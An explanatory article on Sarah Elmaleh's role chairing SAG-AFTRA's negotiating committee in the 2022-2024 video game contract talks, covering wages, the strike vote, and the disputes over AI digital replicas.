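# Sarah Elmaleh and the video game contract talks that led to the 2024 SAG-AFTRA strike

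## What contract was being renegotiated, and what was Sarah Elmaleh's role?

The Interactive Media Agreement (IMA) is the main video game contract of SAG-AFTRA, the American union of actors, voice performers, stunt performers and broadcasters, which has about 160,000 members. From October 2022 to July 2024, the union and a group of large game companies negotiated over a new IMA. They settled most of the terms but could not agree on artificial intelligence, and the union called a strike. Sarah Elmaleh, a voice actor and director, chaired the union's negotiating committee, the panel of working game performers that set its bargaining positions. She also spoke publicly for the union's position on AI.

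### The contract and the two sides

The IMA sets scale, the minimum pay for a session, along with working conditions and contributions to health and retirement plans. In 2013 scale was roughly $800 to $825 for a four-hour session, and performers could negotiate for more. Unlike film and television actors, game performers do not get residuals, which are payments that continue while a work earns money, so the session fee matters more in games than elsewhere. Most games use non-union performers, and the IMA covers only productions whose makers have signed it.

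The agreement covers more than 2,500 performers, according to the union's figures in ABC News' *Hollywood's video game actors want to avoid a strike*. That is under 2 percent of the union's membership. Voice actors form the "off-camera" group. The "on-camera" group includes stunt performers and motion capture performers, whose recorded movements animate characters. The contract also covers stunt coordinators, singers, dancers, puppeteers and background performers. This range matters because the last dispute in the talks was over how far AI protections should extend beyond voices.

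The union was negotiating with what its paperwork calls a "convenience bargaining group", a group of companies that choose to negotiate jointly. A SAG-AFTRA contract form shows that other producers can adopt the resulting terms by signing a letter of adherence, so the terms would reach well beyond the group's own members.

Lists of the group name either nine or ten companies. In September 2023 SAG-AFTRA (2023) named nine: Activision, Blindlight, Disney Character Voices, Electronic Arts, Formosa Interactive, Insomniac Games, Take 2, VoiceWorks and WB Games. Press reports that autumn, including Game Informer's *SAG-AFTRA Members Vote Yes To Authorize Video Game Strike* and TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA, Video Game Companies to Resume Contract Negotiations*, also listed Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*. When SAG-AFTRA called the strike in July 2024, it listed ten companies, adding Llama Productions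 LLC, which belongs to Epic according to MLex's *SAG-AFTRA says Llama Productions replaced members with AI without notice* (2025). The counts therefore differ by whether they include Epic, though it is unclear whether Epic took part from the first session.

### From the 2016 strike to November 2022

The previous full renegotiation had also led to a strike. In 2015 and 2016 the union wanted a form of residual, an extra $825 per session for every 2 million copies a game sold, up to 8 million copies. The companies offered an upfront bonus that rose with the number of sessions, from $50 for one to $950 for eight or more. Analysts thought the two plans were nearly equal for a profitable game. But the union wanted the contract to describe the money as a buyout of residuals, and the companies feared that this wording would strengthen the union's position in the next negotiation. Members went on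 strike in October 2016 for 340 days.

The contract that ended the strike gave performers bonus payments tied to sessions worked, but no residuals. Kotaku later called the gains in pay "imperfect but meaningful". The union had also made two demands that would come up again in later talks. It wanted performers to get more information before accepting a role, because game companies guard unreleased projects closely and some actors had recorded parts without learning which game they were for. It also wanted limits on vocally stressful work such as screaming. Some voice actors complained that the settlement contained no specific terms on vocal stress.

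The new contract took effect on November 8, 2017, and was due to run for three years. It contained no AI protections. In 2020, during the pandemic, the union's standing committee for games proposed extending it instead of opening full negotiations. The extension moved the end date to November 7, 2022. WorthPlaying reported that it raised wages by 3% a year and health and retirement contributions by 0.5%, and that both the committee and the union's Executive Committee approved it unanimously.

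The extension kept a contract with no AI terms in force for two more years, though nobody seems to have treated it as a decision about AI. During those years, amateurs gained the means to clone a game actor's voice. By the time bargaining began in October 2022, the union's officers thought the stakes had changed. Comparing the new dispute with the old one, Ray Rodriguez, the union's chief contracts officer, told Kotaku that residuals are "irrelevant if you've been replaced by a machine".

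The IMA expired on November 7, 2022, with no new agreement in place. SAG-AFTRA had terminated it for all producers before that date, according to the same contract form that describes the bargaining group. Members kept working month to month while the talks continued.

### Elmaleh's career and her office

After graduating from Wesleyan University in 2007, Elmaleh acted in New York theater for a few years and found voice auditions more playful than other kinds. She became known among small developers for playing Katie in *Gone Home* (2013), an acclaimed independent game. In 2015 she moved to Los Angeles to work on big-budget games and voted to authorize a strike, which she later took part in. A referral from Jennifer Hale, who voiced the female Commander Shepard in *Mass Effect*, helped her find an agent in California. In 2019 she appeared in *Gears 5* and played the female lead in *Anthem*.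 Her website says she provided both the voice and the performance capture for the *Anthem* role, so she had done both the off-camera and the on-camera work that the IMA covers. She also directs other actors, on *Fortnite* and on independent games such as *The Wreck*, and advises developers on casting, recording and dealing with the union.

Much of this work was for the companies she later bargained with. Electronic Arts published *Anthem*, Activision publishes *Call of Duty*, and Insomniac made *Spider-Man: Miles Morales*, in which she also acted. Her website includes a warm testimonial from a dialogue coordinator at Insomniac. That history probably helps explain why she tends to talk about developers as collaborators, even when she is criticizing their employers.

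The voice actor Keythe Farley, not Elmaleh, headed the standing committee when the union extended the contract in 2020. Elmaleh was chair of the negotiating committee by September 22, 2023, according to a SAG-AFTRA podcast notice (2023) that also listed the performers Zeke Alton and Andi Norris as members. In GamesBeat's *How SAG-AFTRA union views AI and gaming negotiations*, she says only that she joined the committee "a number of years ago" and later accepted a request to chair it. It is unclear exactly when she became chair.

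The post is unpaid. The committee routinely considers productions' requests for waivers, which are exceptions to the contract, and can grant them where they create work without setting a harmful precedent. In a bargaining year it also turns members' complaints into proposals. Members raise these complaints at what the union calls wages and working conditions meetings, and Elmaleh told GamesBeat that the committee added individual conversations and informal "temperature checks". The committee heard a great deal of alarm about AI, and some quieter interest in it.

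Elmaleh and the rest of the committee advised the union's negotiators. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's national executive director, was the chief negotiator, and he worked with Rodriguez and a staff of contract specialists. The National Board held the power to call a strike. It eventually delegated that power to Crabtree-Ireland, subject to the committee's "advice and consent", in SAG-AFTRA's words. Elmaleh and her colleagues could therefore shape a proposal and had a formal say in whether to strike, but neither she nor the committee could call a strike alone.

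The performers did not argue their case to the companies face to face either. Each side deliberated separately, and lawyers carried the proposals between them. Elmaleh thought this hampered the talks on AI. She told GamesBeat in March 2024, after some seventeen months of talks, that she still wished she knew what the companies wanted to use the technology for, so that the committee could write terms to suit. It had instead drafted terms for the uses it could imagine. This is one side's account, and the companies may have had commercial reasons for keeping their plans to themselves. But it helps explain why the union wanted rules broad enough to cover uses that nobody had described to it.

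### What she thought about AI

Her unease about the technology predates the talks. In April 2021 a fan of *The Witcher 3* released a trailer for a home-made addition to the game, with new lines for its hero, Geralt. The original actor had not recorded them; the fan had spliced together old dialogue for some and generated others with CyberVoice, a speech synthesis system from a Russian company. Listeners could not tell which were which. Elmaleh said in Vice's *This 'Witcher 3' Mod Got Geralt to Read New Lines* that she was "both impressed, and…queasy?" She worried about what would happen to actors' pay when a professional developer needed one more line and the actor was unavailable. She also objected to treating a performance as an asset to extract, and said that in a good session even the actor does not know what is about to come out. She did not object to amateur additions as such, and had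 voiced characters in one before BioWare, the studio behind *Anthem*, hired her.

By September 2023, when members authorized a strike by a vote of 98.32%, Elmaleh had summed up the union's demands as transparency, consent and compensation. She presented these as linked conditions. Consent depends on transparency because performers cannot meaningfully agree to something without knowing what a company intends to make. If new material draws on a performance, the performer should be paid for the value it contributes, even if they were absent when the material was made. Her example of how these conditions can fail was the rider, an extra agreement that a performer signs alongside the main contract, sometimes on the day of work. She told Kotaku that companies could bury AI rights in language that was hard to understand or easy to miss. A performer who signed such a rider would have agreed to its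 terms without the understanding she considered necessary for consent.

The demand for transparency is especially strong in games because actors seldom see a script in advance and often know little about the project. Elmaleh told GamesBeat that actors are protected by the chance to object in the recording booth, when they first see a line, that the character or a person of their own background would not say it. Sometimes the objection also prevents a mistake in the game. A digital replica, a model made from a performer's work that can generate new performances, removes that chance because the actor no longer has to record the line. She wanted the contract to restore the conversation by requiring it. This seems to be her best argument, since performers lose the chance to object even if they are paid in full.

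Elmaleh proposed that rules for tools that change every few months should ignore the details of the technology and regulate what she called the "verb," the act of creating material derived from an actor without the actor present. Anyone who did this, by any method, would have to inform the actor, ask for consent, and pay. She expected the payment terms would need revising as production methods changed, and assumed the parties would return to the subject every three years anyway.

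The approach works well when a company copies one known performer. It is harder to apply to a synthetic performance, which a generative system produces without replicating any one person's sessions, because someone must first establish whose work the material came from. When GamesBeat raised the problem of untraceable training data, Elmaleh agreed that people were losing the ability to track what goes into such systems and said this deserved scrutiny. She pointed to lawsuits and pending legislation on what companies may put into a model.

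She did not think replicas were harmful in themselves. She suggested that, if the three conditions are met, a replica is like a prosthetic, an extra arm that lets a performer do more work while the value goes back to that performer. If they are not met, actors' recordings become what she described to ABC News as "grist for the mill that displaces us", and companies do not have to call the actors back or tell them what the recordings were used to make.

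She called the prosthetic metaphor a work in progress. It describes the actor who has been copied but mostly leaves out the actors a studio would otherwise have hired. If a star agrees to have a replica voice fifty minor characters, the star can take on more roles, but some less established performers don't get hired. Scott Lambright, who has voiced monsters and background characters, made a similar point when he told ABC News that actors gain the confidence for larger roles by playing small ones. The copied actor's consent doesn't help the performers who lose work. Compensation for the copied actor might help them indirectly, if it makes replicas expensive enough that studios still want to hire other actors.

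Zeke Alton, her colleague on the committee, raised the opposing argument about scale in Fortune's *Voice actors face a reckoning in the age of AI* (2024). He asked how a studio could fill thousands of planets with talking characters while paying an actor for each one, and said that at some point this becomes unreasonable. Elmaleh was more doubtful when the same argument came up for small developers. She told GamesBeat that she had worked with teams at every level of budget and that actors are easy to find. She said a developer who believes a game needs AI because it is cheap should first ask what performance is worth to that game. Her argument applies better to a small studio with a modest cast than to a game on the scale Alton described.

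Elmaleh's position rested on a broader belief that no particular use of a technology is inevitable just because it is possible. She told Kotaku that a union exists to give workers a chance to dictate what fair work looks like. She argued that the terms for using voice cloning were open to bargaining, not that the technology would fail or that studios would lose interest in it.

In February 2024 Elmaleh told Fortune that she had "always been one of the more conservative voices" on AI-generated speech but now considered herself more agnostic. A month later she told GamesBeat that she was "more allergic" to the technology than some others on the committee, mainly because she loves the working day that it might replace. Respectful conversations with developers of the tools had resolved many of her concerns. One of those developers was Replica Studios, a voice-cloning company with which the union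 had signed an agreement in January 2024, surprising and angering some members. She said she would probably decide case by case, based on whether she trusted the developer and the use.

She readily accepted some uses of AI, such as cleaning up a recording late in production, making a character sound older or younger, or replacing an actor's voice for strenuous work. Game actors record long runs of screams, grunts and death cries, called efforts, and some turn down jobs to avoid the strain. Elmaleh enjoys performing and directing efforts, but she had heard from actors who would welcome a voice replica for the stressful parts, and she thought it might open roles to them. As chair, she said, she had to build an ethical framework that allowed for their choices as well as her own. Alton went further and was open to tools that spared movement performers some of the jumps, falls and deaths they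 act out.

Elmaleh cited a poll by the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA) as evidence that performers in general were divided, saying it showed an almost 50-50 split on openness to the technology. NAVA's *The State of Voiceover* (2024) drew 1,798 responses between January 26 and February 15, 2024. An independent group of voice actors ran it under NAVA's sponsorship and found respondents through social media posts, voiceover groups on Facebook and an email list of more than 3,000 actors. Because respondents chose whether to take part, people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to answer. The poll asked whether they would be open to having a synthetic version of their voice "ethically created in the future". A yes to that is close to a yes to Elmaleh's own conditions, and is weak evidence of support for AI voices on whatever terms a studio offers. She liked the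 poll because it reached both union and non-union actors, but it surveyed people who work with their voices, and she herself pointed out that the IMA also covers movement performers.

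## Why did members authorize a strike in September 2023?

By September 2023 the union and the companies had held five bargaining sessions, each lasting several days, and the old contract had expired ten months earlier. The union said that AI, wages and safety stood in the way of a deal. It set out its case in the booklet that accompanied the ballot, SAG-AFTRA's *Interactive Media (Video Game) Strike Authorization 2023* (2023). The booklet gives both sides' wage figures, but the union wrote it to campaign for a yes vote.

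The companies described the same talks more hopefully. Their representative, Audrey Cooling, said in a statement carried in Axios' *SAG-AFTRA authorizes strike against video game companies* (2023) that the two sides had tentatively agreed on over half of the proposals. She did not say which ones. The union also acknowledged gains in some areas. Both accounts can be true, because a minor change to working conditions counts as one proposal, just as a rule on AI does.

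### The pay dispute

The union and the companies each proposed three raises over a three-year term. Kotaku reported the same percentages as the union, and the companies did not dispute them in a statement published alongside. The last row of the table applies these raises to a hypothetical session that paid $1,000 under the old contract.

| | Union's proposal | Companies' offer |
|---|---|---|
| First raise | 11%, backdated to November 2022 | 5%, starting at ratification |
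| Second year | 4% | 4% |
| Third year | 4% | 3% |
| Total, compounded | 20.1% | 12.5% |
| A $1,000 session by the third year | $1,201 | $1,125 |

Most of the gap came from the first raise, and the starting date widened it. Under the union's plan, someone who had recorded ten of these $1,000 sessions since the old contract expired would receive $1,100 in back pay. Under the companies' plan, that person would receive no back pay, and each further month of talks would save the companies money.

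The union said that under the companies' offer its members would "likely be making less in real dollars in 2025" than in 2020. This September 2023 forecast can now be checked against official figures. According to SAG-AFTRA's *2020 Extension Agreement* (2020), its two 3% raises took effect on November 8, 2020 and November 14, 2021. The 2021 raise and the companies' offer together would have put scale 15.9% above its November 2020 level by the end of the new term (1.03 × 1.1248 = 1.1585).

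The consumer price index for urban households rose 24.6%, from 260.229 in November 2020 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Consumer Price Index*, 2020) to 324.122 in November 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Consumer Price Index*, 2025). Dividing the growth in scale pay (1.1585) by the growth in prices (1.2455) gives 0.930, so a session at scale would have bought about 7% less in November 2025 than five years before.

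The union did not say which months it was comparing, and the size of the loss depends on them. The loss is about 4% from October 2020, just before that year's raise, to November 2025. The comparison most favorable to the companies runs from October 2020 to November 2024, when the third-year raise would have been new, and it still shows a loss of about 1.5%. The union's claim therefore holds, at least for scale. Performers who negotiated more than the minimum might have done better or worse.

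The union's own proposal would have raised scale by 23.7% between November 2020 and November 2025, slightly less than prices rose. Measured from October 2020, it would have left performers about 2% ahead of inflation. The raises would have done little more than keep up with inflation, which was the union's stated reason for needing them.

The union was asking film and television employers for the same raises of 11%, 4% and 4%, according to its announcement of the vote, *Interactive Media (Video Game) Agreement Strike Authorization*. It also argued that the game companies could afford the raises because their worldwide revenue had exceeded $19 billion the previous year. Revenue without profit figures does not show what the companies could pay. But so few performers work under the IMA that the difference between the two offers was probably small compared with the budgets of the biggest games.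 The two sides eventually agreed on pay, with a first raise of 15.17% in the 2025 contract, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA union members approve end of strike with game firms over AI*.

### Safety and AI

Several of the safety proposals would have extended protections that performers already had elsewhere. Off-camera performers were entitled to five minutes' rest in every hour, but the IMA gave on-camera performers no rest periods. The union wanted the same five minutes for them, and a medic on set whenever performers did stunts or other hazardous work, as there would be on a film or television set.

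The union also proposed barring employers from asking for stunts in self-taped auditions, which performers record themselves and send to the people casting a game. The IMA had no rules for these auditions, and a performer attempting a fall at home may have no stunt coordinator or medic nearby.

The union also sought protection from vocal stress, an issue in the 2016 strike. In the 2017 settlement, the companies had agreed to keep working with the union on the problem during that contract, according to SAG-AFTRA (2017). The union's 2023 campaign material did not specify the protections it wanted, and Cooling's statement did not discuss any of the safety proposals, so the companies' reasons for not accepting them are unclear.

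The union wanted companies to get informed consent and pay appropriately whenever they made or used a digital replica, or used members' performances to train an AI system. It later changed its position on training. The union argued that cheap voice-cloning tools were already easy to find online, and that without new terms a company could also reuse a performer's face and movements in any number of characters without the performer's knowledge.

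### The vote and who took part

The negotiating committee and the National Board unanimously recommended a strike authorization. Under SAG-AFTRA's constitution, the board may declare a strike if at least 75% of the affected members who vote are in favor. The clause sets no minimum turnout. It also lets the board call a strike without a vote in an emergency, when an employer tries to impose a final offer or end an agreement. The union did not say that the companies had done either.

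The union mailed voting instructions on September 5, and members could vote online or request a paper ballot. Voting closed at 5 p.m. Pacific time on September 25. That evening SAG-AFTRA announced that 98.32% of voters had approved the strike authorization, with 34,687 ballots cast and a turnout of 27.47%. A 2024 SAG-AFTRA article incorrectly dates the result to September 24, when voting was still open.

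Based on these percentages, about 34,100 members voted yes and 580 voted no. Roughly 126,000 members were eligible to vote (34,687 ÷ 0.2747), about fifty times the 2,500 or so who worked under the IMA, the video game contract.

The booklet does not define "eligible members," but the union seems to have opened the video game vote to most of its membership, including people who had never worked on a game. In June 2023, nearly 65,000 members voted on whether to authorize the film and television strike, a turnout of 47.69%, according to HeySoCal's *SAG-AFTRA members overwhelmingly authorize strike* (2023). That implies about 136,000 eligible voters, not many more than in the video game vote.

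The union had used a much smaller electorate in 2017, when members voted on the contract that ended the previous strike. It sent voting cards to only about 7,200 "affected members", and 10% of them voted. The union's constitution says that "members affected thereby" vote both on contracts like the IMA and on strikes, so the union apparently read the phrase more broadly in 2023. The broader reading is arguably reasonable, because the union's rules forbid every member to work for an employer it is striking. A game strike would therefore also bind a television actor who had never recorded for a game but might want to.

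The result is weak evidence of what game performers themselves thought, because so many other members could vote. If game performers had voted at the same rate as everyone else, they would have cast about 690 ballots, or 2% of the total. The rest of the union could have authorized the strike without them. Still, even if all 580 no votes came from people working under the IMA, less than a quarter of that group voted against authorization. The others may have voted yes or not voted at all.

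The negotiating committee's unanimous support is more direct evidence, because its members worked in games. But they had also helped write the demands, so they were likely to think those demands were worth a strike.

The size of the majority is not very informative. Members had authorized a film and television strike with 97.91% of the vote in June. In 2015, they had authorized a strike against game companies with 96%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Game on for SAG-AFTRA members* (2015). A member could vote yes to strengthen the union's bargaining position while hoping never to strike. The union encouraged this thinking by telling members that a no vote would signal to employers that they did not have to offer a fair deal.

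### Why the union wanted the vote then

The next bargaining session was due to begin on September 26, the day after voting closed. The union feared that without more leverage the companies would keep delaying, so the committee and the board wanted the authorization before talks resumed. It would allow the National Board to call a strike at any time after September 26. In its magazine that winter, SAG-AFTRA described the vote as a way to show employers that members' patience was "not unlimited".

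The union's video game negotiators had bargained for eleven months without a strike authorization. In film and television, members had authorized a strike two days before talks began and more than three weeks before the contracts expired.

The other reason for acting in September was the film and television strike, which had begun in July. The union told members that the two disputes were largely over the same issues, and that if a game strike became necessary, it made sense to hold both at once. Two of the game companies, Disney Character Voices and WB Games, belonged to entertainment groups whose film and television businesses the union was already striking. The contracts were legally separate, however, and the union assured members that the game vote would not affect the other strike. A game strike would also have closed off much of the game work, which was among the union jobs still open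 to actors who could not work in film or television.

Elmaleh campaigned for a yes vote and appeared in the podcast that SAG-AFTRA (2023) released three days before voting closed. She also spoke to Kotaku about her mother, a former flight attendant at American Airlines, where attendants were holding their own strike authorization vote. Airlines had once barred attendants from having husbands or children, and Elmaleh thought game performers were in a similar fight to be treated as people. She described union contracts as a way to "insert humanity" into the process through terms workers could enforce.

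By the time the game talks resumed, the chance of striking alongside the rest of Hollywood was already shrinking. The screenwriters' union had reached a deal with the studios on September 24 and ended its strike three days later. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA and Video Game Companies Conclude Scheduled Negotiations With no Deal* reported that SAG-AFTRA was due to return to talks with the studios on October 2.

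The video game bargaining sessions ran from September 26 to 28 and ended without an agreement. SAG-AFTRA said the existing contract would remain in effect while the parties made "final efforts to reach a deal". It did not call a strike or announce a deadline for those efforts. TheWrap wrote that a strike was almost certain if they failed. Talks continued for another ten months before a strike began.

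## What did the two sides disagree about on AI?

By the spring of 2024 the talks had narrowed to AI. Within weeks of calling the strike that July, SAG-AFTRA published *Comparison of Union and Employer Proposals on Artificial Intelligence*, a clause-by-clause account of the dispute. It is one side's account, which mostly paraphrases the companies' terms and mixes the union's objections in with them. In an accompanying letter, SAG-AFTRA asked members to share the document and press the companies to resume talks.

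The companies do not appear to have published their own text of the offer, which their spokesperson, Cooling, described in short statements. The closest source for their wording is a March 2025 chart in which SAG-AFTRA (2025) reproduced contract language from both sides. Both sides had changed their positions by then, so the chart helps explain the 2024 terms but cannot confirm them.

### Whose work the rules would protect

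The union proposed to treat any digital model that could generate new performance as a digital replica, and to give the original performer rights to consent, compensation and transparency. It had already put similar terms into its *Interim Interactive Media Agreement*, a contract that individual producers could sign during the strike. The agreement's definition of a digital replica covers both on-camera and off-camera performers.

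By the union's account, the companies would treat a model as a digital replica only under three conditions:

- The new performance had to be "readily identifiable and attributable to that performer".
- One performance had to correspond to one character.
- The companies had to regard the person as a "performer" at all.

Suppose one actor voices a creature and two others act out its movements. The studio then uses their recordings to build AI models that can produce new growls and attacks. The union's definition protects all three people, while the companies' conditions leave at least one of them unprotected.

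| Condition | Voice actor | Two movement performers |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable as the performer | Probably not, if the creature growls | Almost certainly not |
| One performance, one character | Unclear | No, if the studio blends their movements |
| Counts as a "performer" | Yes | In dispute |

It is unclear whether the voice actor meets the condition, because the union's summary can be read two ways. If the condition applies to the whole creature, even a famous voice actor would fail it, because three people contributed to the creature. If it applies only to the voice model, the actor meets it, because one voice matches one character. The 2025 chart does not fully settle this. According to SAG-AFTRA, the companies had by then confirmed that they meant one actor to one character, and the union took this to exclude blended voices and movements.

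The identifiability condition probably mattered most for voice actors. SAG-AFTRA told members that the condition would exclude most voice work, including character voices, efforts (sounds such as grunts and screams) and voice matching (imitating an existing voice). The union gave no figures, but its reasoning is sound, since studios often hire game actors to sound like someone or something else. Andi Norris of the negotiating committee made the same point about physical performance: "I am a zombie, I am a soldier, I am a zombie soldier."

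This description of the offer was harsher than the one the union gave before the strike, when it told ABC News that the companies were willing to protect voice actors but not stunt and motion capture performers. The companies may have changed their terms in between, or the union may have come to see the identifiability condition as a larger problem. TheWrap reported that on the day of the strike call, Elmaleh described the companies' provisions as "partially but dangerously incomplete", which falls between the union's two descriptions.

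The union later accepted a version of the condition. In its March 2025 proposal, a replica had to be either identifiable as the performer or attributable to them through contracts and other business records. The companies' earlier wording had required both. Under the union's version, a studio's own records could establish that a creature's voice came from a particular actor, no matter how it sounded.

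### "Performers" and "data"

Cooling said in a statement that the offer required "consent and fair compensation to all performers working under the IMA" (PocketGamer.biz, *SAG-AFTRA members go on video games strike over AI*). But Rodriguez, speaking for the union, told reporters that the companies had told the union "point blank" that they did not necessarily consider everyone who records movement to be a performer under the contract. He added that they treated some physical performances as "data" (Parvini, 2024, *Hollywood video game performers are going on strike*).

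Both statements can be true if someone who records a creature's movements is not a "performer", because an offer could then protect all performers and still leave that person out. In August, Cooling said the offer covered "anyone employed under" the contract, in a statement quoted in *Video Game Performers Want Their Work Protected From Unregulated AI* (Parvini, 2024). That wording avoids the word "performer", but it doesn't settle whether the offer protects that person, because the two sides also disagreed about which movement work the contract covered.

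Rodriguez described the companies' position more carefully than the union did in writing. He spoke of "some" performances and said the companies did "not necessarily" count everyone, while the union's comparison and letter present the companies as generally viewing movement performers' work as data. His account is probably the safer guide to what the companies said in the talks, though neither version comes from the companies themselves.

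The existing contract gives the union a good argument. The wage table that SAG-AFTRA (2020) issued for the extended IMA sets the same day rate, $956.75, for on-camera and off-camera performers, and has separate rates for dancers. It would be odd to set a minimum wage for people whose work was not performance. But the table does not show that every motion capture session falls under the contract. SAG-AFTRA's (2024) separate contract for localization, the adaptation of games for other languages and markets, has producers affirm a "preexisting interpretation" that performers include people doing motion and performance capture. The union offered that contract itself, so it is not evidence that the companies shared this interpretation.

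The companies did not publicly explain what they meant by "data". Part of the reason may be how game animation works. Parvini describes how animators cut motion capture recordings into short pieces and chain them together in response to the player. A single walk can go through many edits and end up on many characters, which makes it harder to trace than a line of dialogue. In March 2025, the union accepted that nearly all movement during play works this way, and it asked for no new consent or payment for the traditional technique.

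That is a better reason to write different rules for movement than to say that the person in the suit was not performing. Noshir Dalal, who played Bode Akuna in *Star Wars Jedi: Survivor*, told Parvini that players spend far more time with the work of stunt and movement performers than with his scenes. He once swung a sledgehammer so many times in a motion capture session that he tore a tendon in his forearm.

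In the later talks, the two sides still did not fully agree on how far the contract's mandatory coverage extends. A tentatively agreed clause in SAG-AFTRA's *Comparison of Union and Employer Proposals as of May 2, 2025* (2025) has both parties "reserve their respective positions" on the issue.

### Highly paid performers

The dispute over the word "performer" does not explain every difference between the two descriptions of the offer. According to SAG-AFTRA, the companies' replica rules would not apply to anyone who earned more than five times scale. At the IMA's rate of $956.75, that threshold would be $4,783.75, presumably per session. Nobody seems to have doubted that these people were performers. If the union described the clause accurately, and it was still in the offer when the strike began, Cooling's "all performers" was too broad.

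The companies may have reasoned that actors at this level have agents and can negotiate their own terms. The union accepted something similar for overtime, which its interim contract calculates at no more than double scale, however much a performer earns. But that cap only limits a payment, whereas the companies' clause would have removed the contractual right to refuse a replica. An actor who wanted that right would have had to negotiate for it individually.

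The identifiability condition excluded performers whom nobody would recognize in the finished game, and the pay threshold would also have excluded many of the well-known actors whom people would recognize.

### What performers would learn before consenting

The two sides agreed on much of what a company would have to disclose before making a replica. Performers would get the same information they already received when hired, which was set out in the settlement of the previous strike. SAG-AFTRA's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2017) lists the game's code name and genre, whether the game is based on an existing work, whether the actor is returning to a role, and whether the job involves profanity, racial slurs, or sexual or violent content. Both sides would also have required companies to disclose plans for procedurally generated dialogue, which the game combines or writes while someone is playing.

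The union wanted two more disclosures. One was whether the replica's dialogue would be religious, endorse a political position or candidate, or disparage a protected class. This would have partly replaced the chance to object in the recording booth, which Elmaleh feared actors would lose. But the requirement is hard to apply to procedurally generated dialogue because, as the union said, nobody can know in advance what such a system will generate in the actor's voice. A company could ensure that the dialogue matched its disclosure only by limiting what the system could produce. The union's March 2025 proposal no longer included this disclosure.

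The other disclosure was whether the company would blend the performer's voice with someone else's. The union kept this demand because of how the companies defined a replica. A blended voice might not meet the one-to-one condition, so an actor could agree to a replica without being told about the blending, and then have no rights over the result. The disclosure would have mattered much less if the companies had accepted the union's definition.

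### What the consent would cover

The union wanted any strike over the IMA to suspend performers' consent, so that a company could not generate new work from replicas of people who were refusing to record. The companies would have suspended consent only for games that went into production after the union gave notice that it was ending the contract. They also wanted to keep using replicas for procedurally generated dialogue, even in games covered by the strike.

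The IMA already exempted some games from a strike through a clause called Sideletter 6. But SAG-AFTRA pointed out in 2025 that performers could decide whether to accept sessions on those games. A replica would take away that choice, because the studio could keep producing new lines in an actor's voice while the actor stayed home in support of the strike.

The exception for procedurally generated dialogue is easier to defend. Without it, if a game on sale used a replica to produce dialogue during play, a strike might force the game's maker to patch it and silence a character that players had paid for. In the later chart, the companies limited this exception to replicas already built into a game when the strike began. The union's concern still applies to these replicas, because they can produce new performance throughout a strike.

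The two sides also disagreed about which uses of a replica should require consent and payment. The union wanted both for any use, including the temporary "scratch" dialogue that developers use to test a scene before they record the final version. According to the union, the companies would have required them only for the commercially released game, exempting scratch dialogue, trailers, promotional material and beta versions, as well as alterations that did not change the "fundamental character" of a performance.

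Neither side wanted to require consent for ordinary editing. The union's interim contract exempts edits such as noise reduction and changes to timing or pitch. They disagreed over the companies' broader phrase, which leaves someone to decide when a change becomes fundamental.

The two sides were willing to negotiate over placeholder and promotional uses. By March 2025 the companies were offering one scale payment per game for preproduction use, but without requiring consent from performers who had already worked on the franchise. The union had accepted the use of replica material in trailers under the contract's existing rules, which it described as one of its major moves toward the companies.

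### Where the prices were close

The two sides had already agreed on a minimum payment for voices. A company would pay one limited integration fee for every 300 lines, or part of 300, spoken by the replica. SAG-AFTRA's *Interactive Media Agreement Producer Guide & FAQ* defines integration as using an excerpt of a performance from one game in another. The 2017 contract had introduced limited integration, which lets a company buy existing lines for use across a franchise at one scale payment per block of 300.

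A replica that spoke 650 lines would earn the actor three fees of $956.75, or $2,870.25 in total, because the last 50 lines start a new block. Under the union's interim contract, a line is ten words on average, or a single sound such as a scream, so 650 lines could amount to about 6,500 words.

Each block of 300 lines would cost the same as a four-hour session at the union minimum. On minimum pay alone, a replica saves money only if the actor would have recorded fewer than 300 lines in a session. A studio could still save on booking, direction and studio time, but the agreed price gives some support to the idea that compensation could keep replicas from undercutting actors.

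For on-camera work, the union wanted at least one full integration fee per game. The companies proposed to estimate how many sessions the performer would have needed to do the replica's work and pay at least scale for each session. The union's later chart lists full integration under the IMA as 125 to 135 percent of total pay, presumably the performer's pay for the original recordings.

Which formula would pay more depends on how many days the performer originally worked and how many days of work the replica replaced. A performer who had recorded for one day at scale would be due about $1,196 to $1,292 under the union's minimum. The companies' formula would pay $956.75 if the replica replaced one day's work, $1,913.50 if it replaced two, and $4,783.75 if it replaced five. For a performer who had originally worked ten days, the union's fee would be roughly $11,960 to $12,920, and the companies'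 formula would pay more only if the replica replaced at least 13 or 14 days of work.

So the companies' offer was better whenever a small amount of recording produced a large amount of new movement, the use performers feared most. The union seems to have recognized the offer's advantages, since by March 2025 it was proposing the same method for on-camera replicas. But it wanted performers to receive a list of completed shots at the end of each day so they could check a company's estimate. According to the union, the companies refused to supply the lists. Neither the method nor the lists would have helped movement performers whom the companies did not consider covered.

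Both pricing systems rely on records that only the company holds. An actor cannot tell whether a replica spoke 600 lines, which earns two fees, or 601, which earns three. SAG-AFTRA acknowledged in *A.I. for Interactive* (2024), its guidance on a related contract, that outsiders had no automatic way to track a replica's use.

The union asked the companies to help develop a usage report during the contract and, until then, to cooperate with requests for the information needed to verify compliance. The companies would agree only to "discuss the feasibility" of tracking systems. Since the union was willing to wait for a full reporting system, the main difference was whether a performer with a specific complaint could insist on an answer.

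### Imitation without a replica

A company might also imitate a performer without making a replica, by prompting a generative AI system for a synthetic performance. Both sides would have required the company to get the performer's consent and pay at least scale, the union minimum, before using the performer's name to prompt a system for a voice. The union also wanted this protection to cover on-camera performances and prompts that used the name of a character uniquely identified with the performer.

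Under the companies' terms, as the union reported them, a studio would need the actor Noshir Dalal's permission to request a voice like "Noshir Dalal". It could request one like "Bode Akuna" without asking him, even if he was the only actor who had played that character. It also wouldn't need his permission to use either name to generate the character's movements. Since players are often more familiar with a character than with the actor, studios could easily have exploited this distinction.

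Elmaleh explained the demand with a case from outside games. The actor Scarlett Johansson had said that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, repeatedly asked her to voice its chatbot and that she declined. In May 2024 OpenAI withdrew Sky, a ChatGPT voice that people suspected of imitating her. According to Fortune (2024), Johansson said the company did so "reluctantly" after her lawyers asked how it had made the voice. In GamesIndustry.biz's *SAG-AFTRA*, Elmaleh said the danger was that a company could hear a performer say no and then get "something approximate" from a generative system, even though the performer had never recorded anything for that company.

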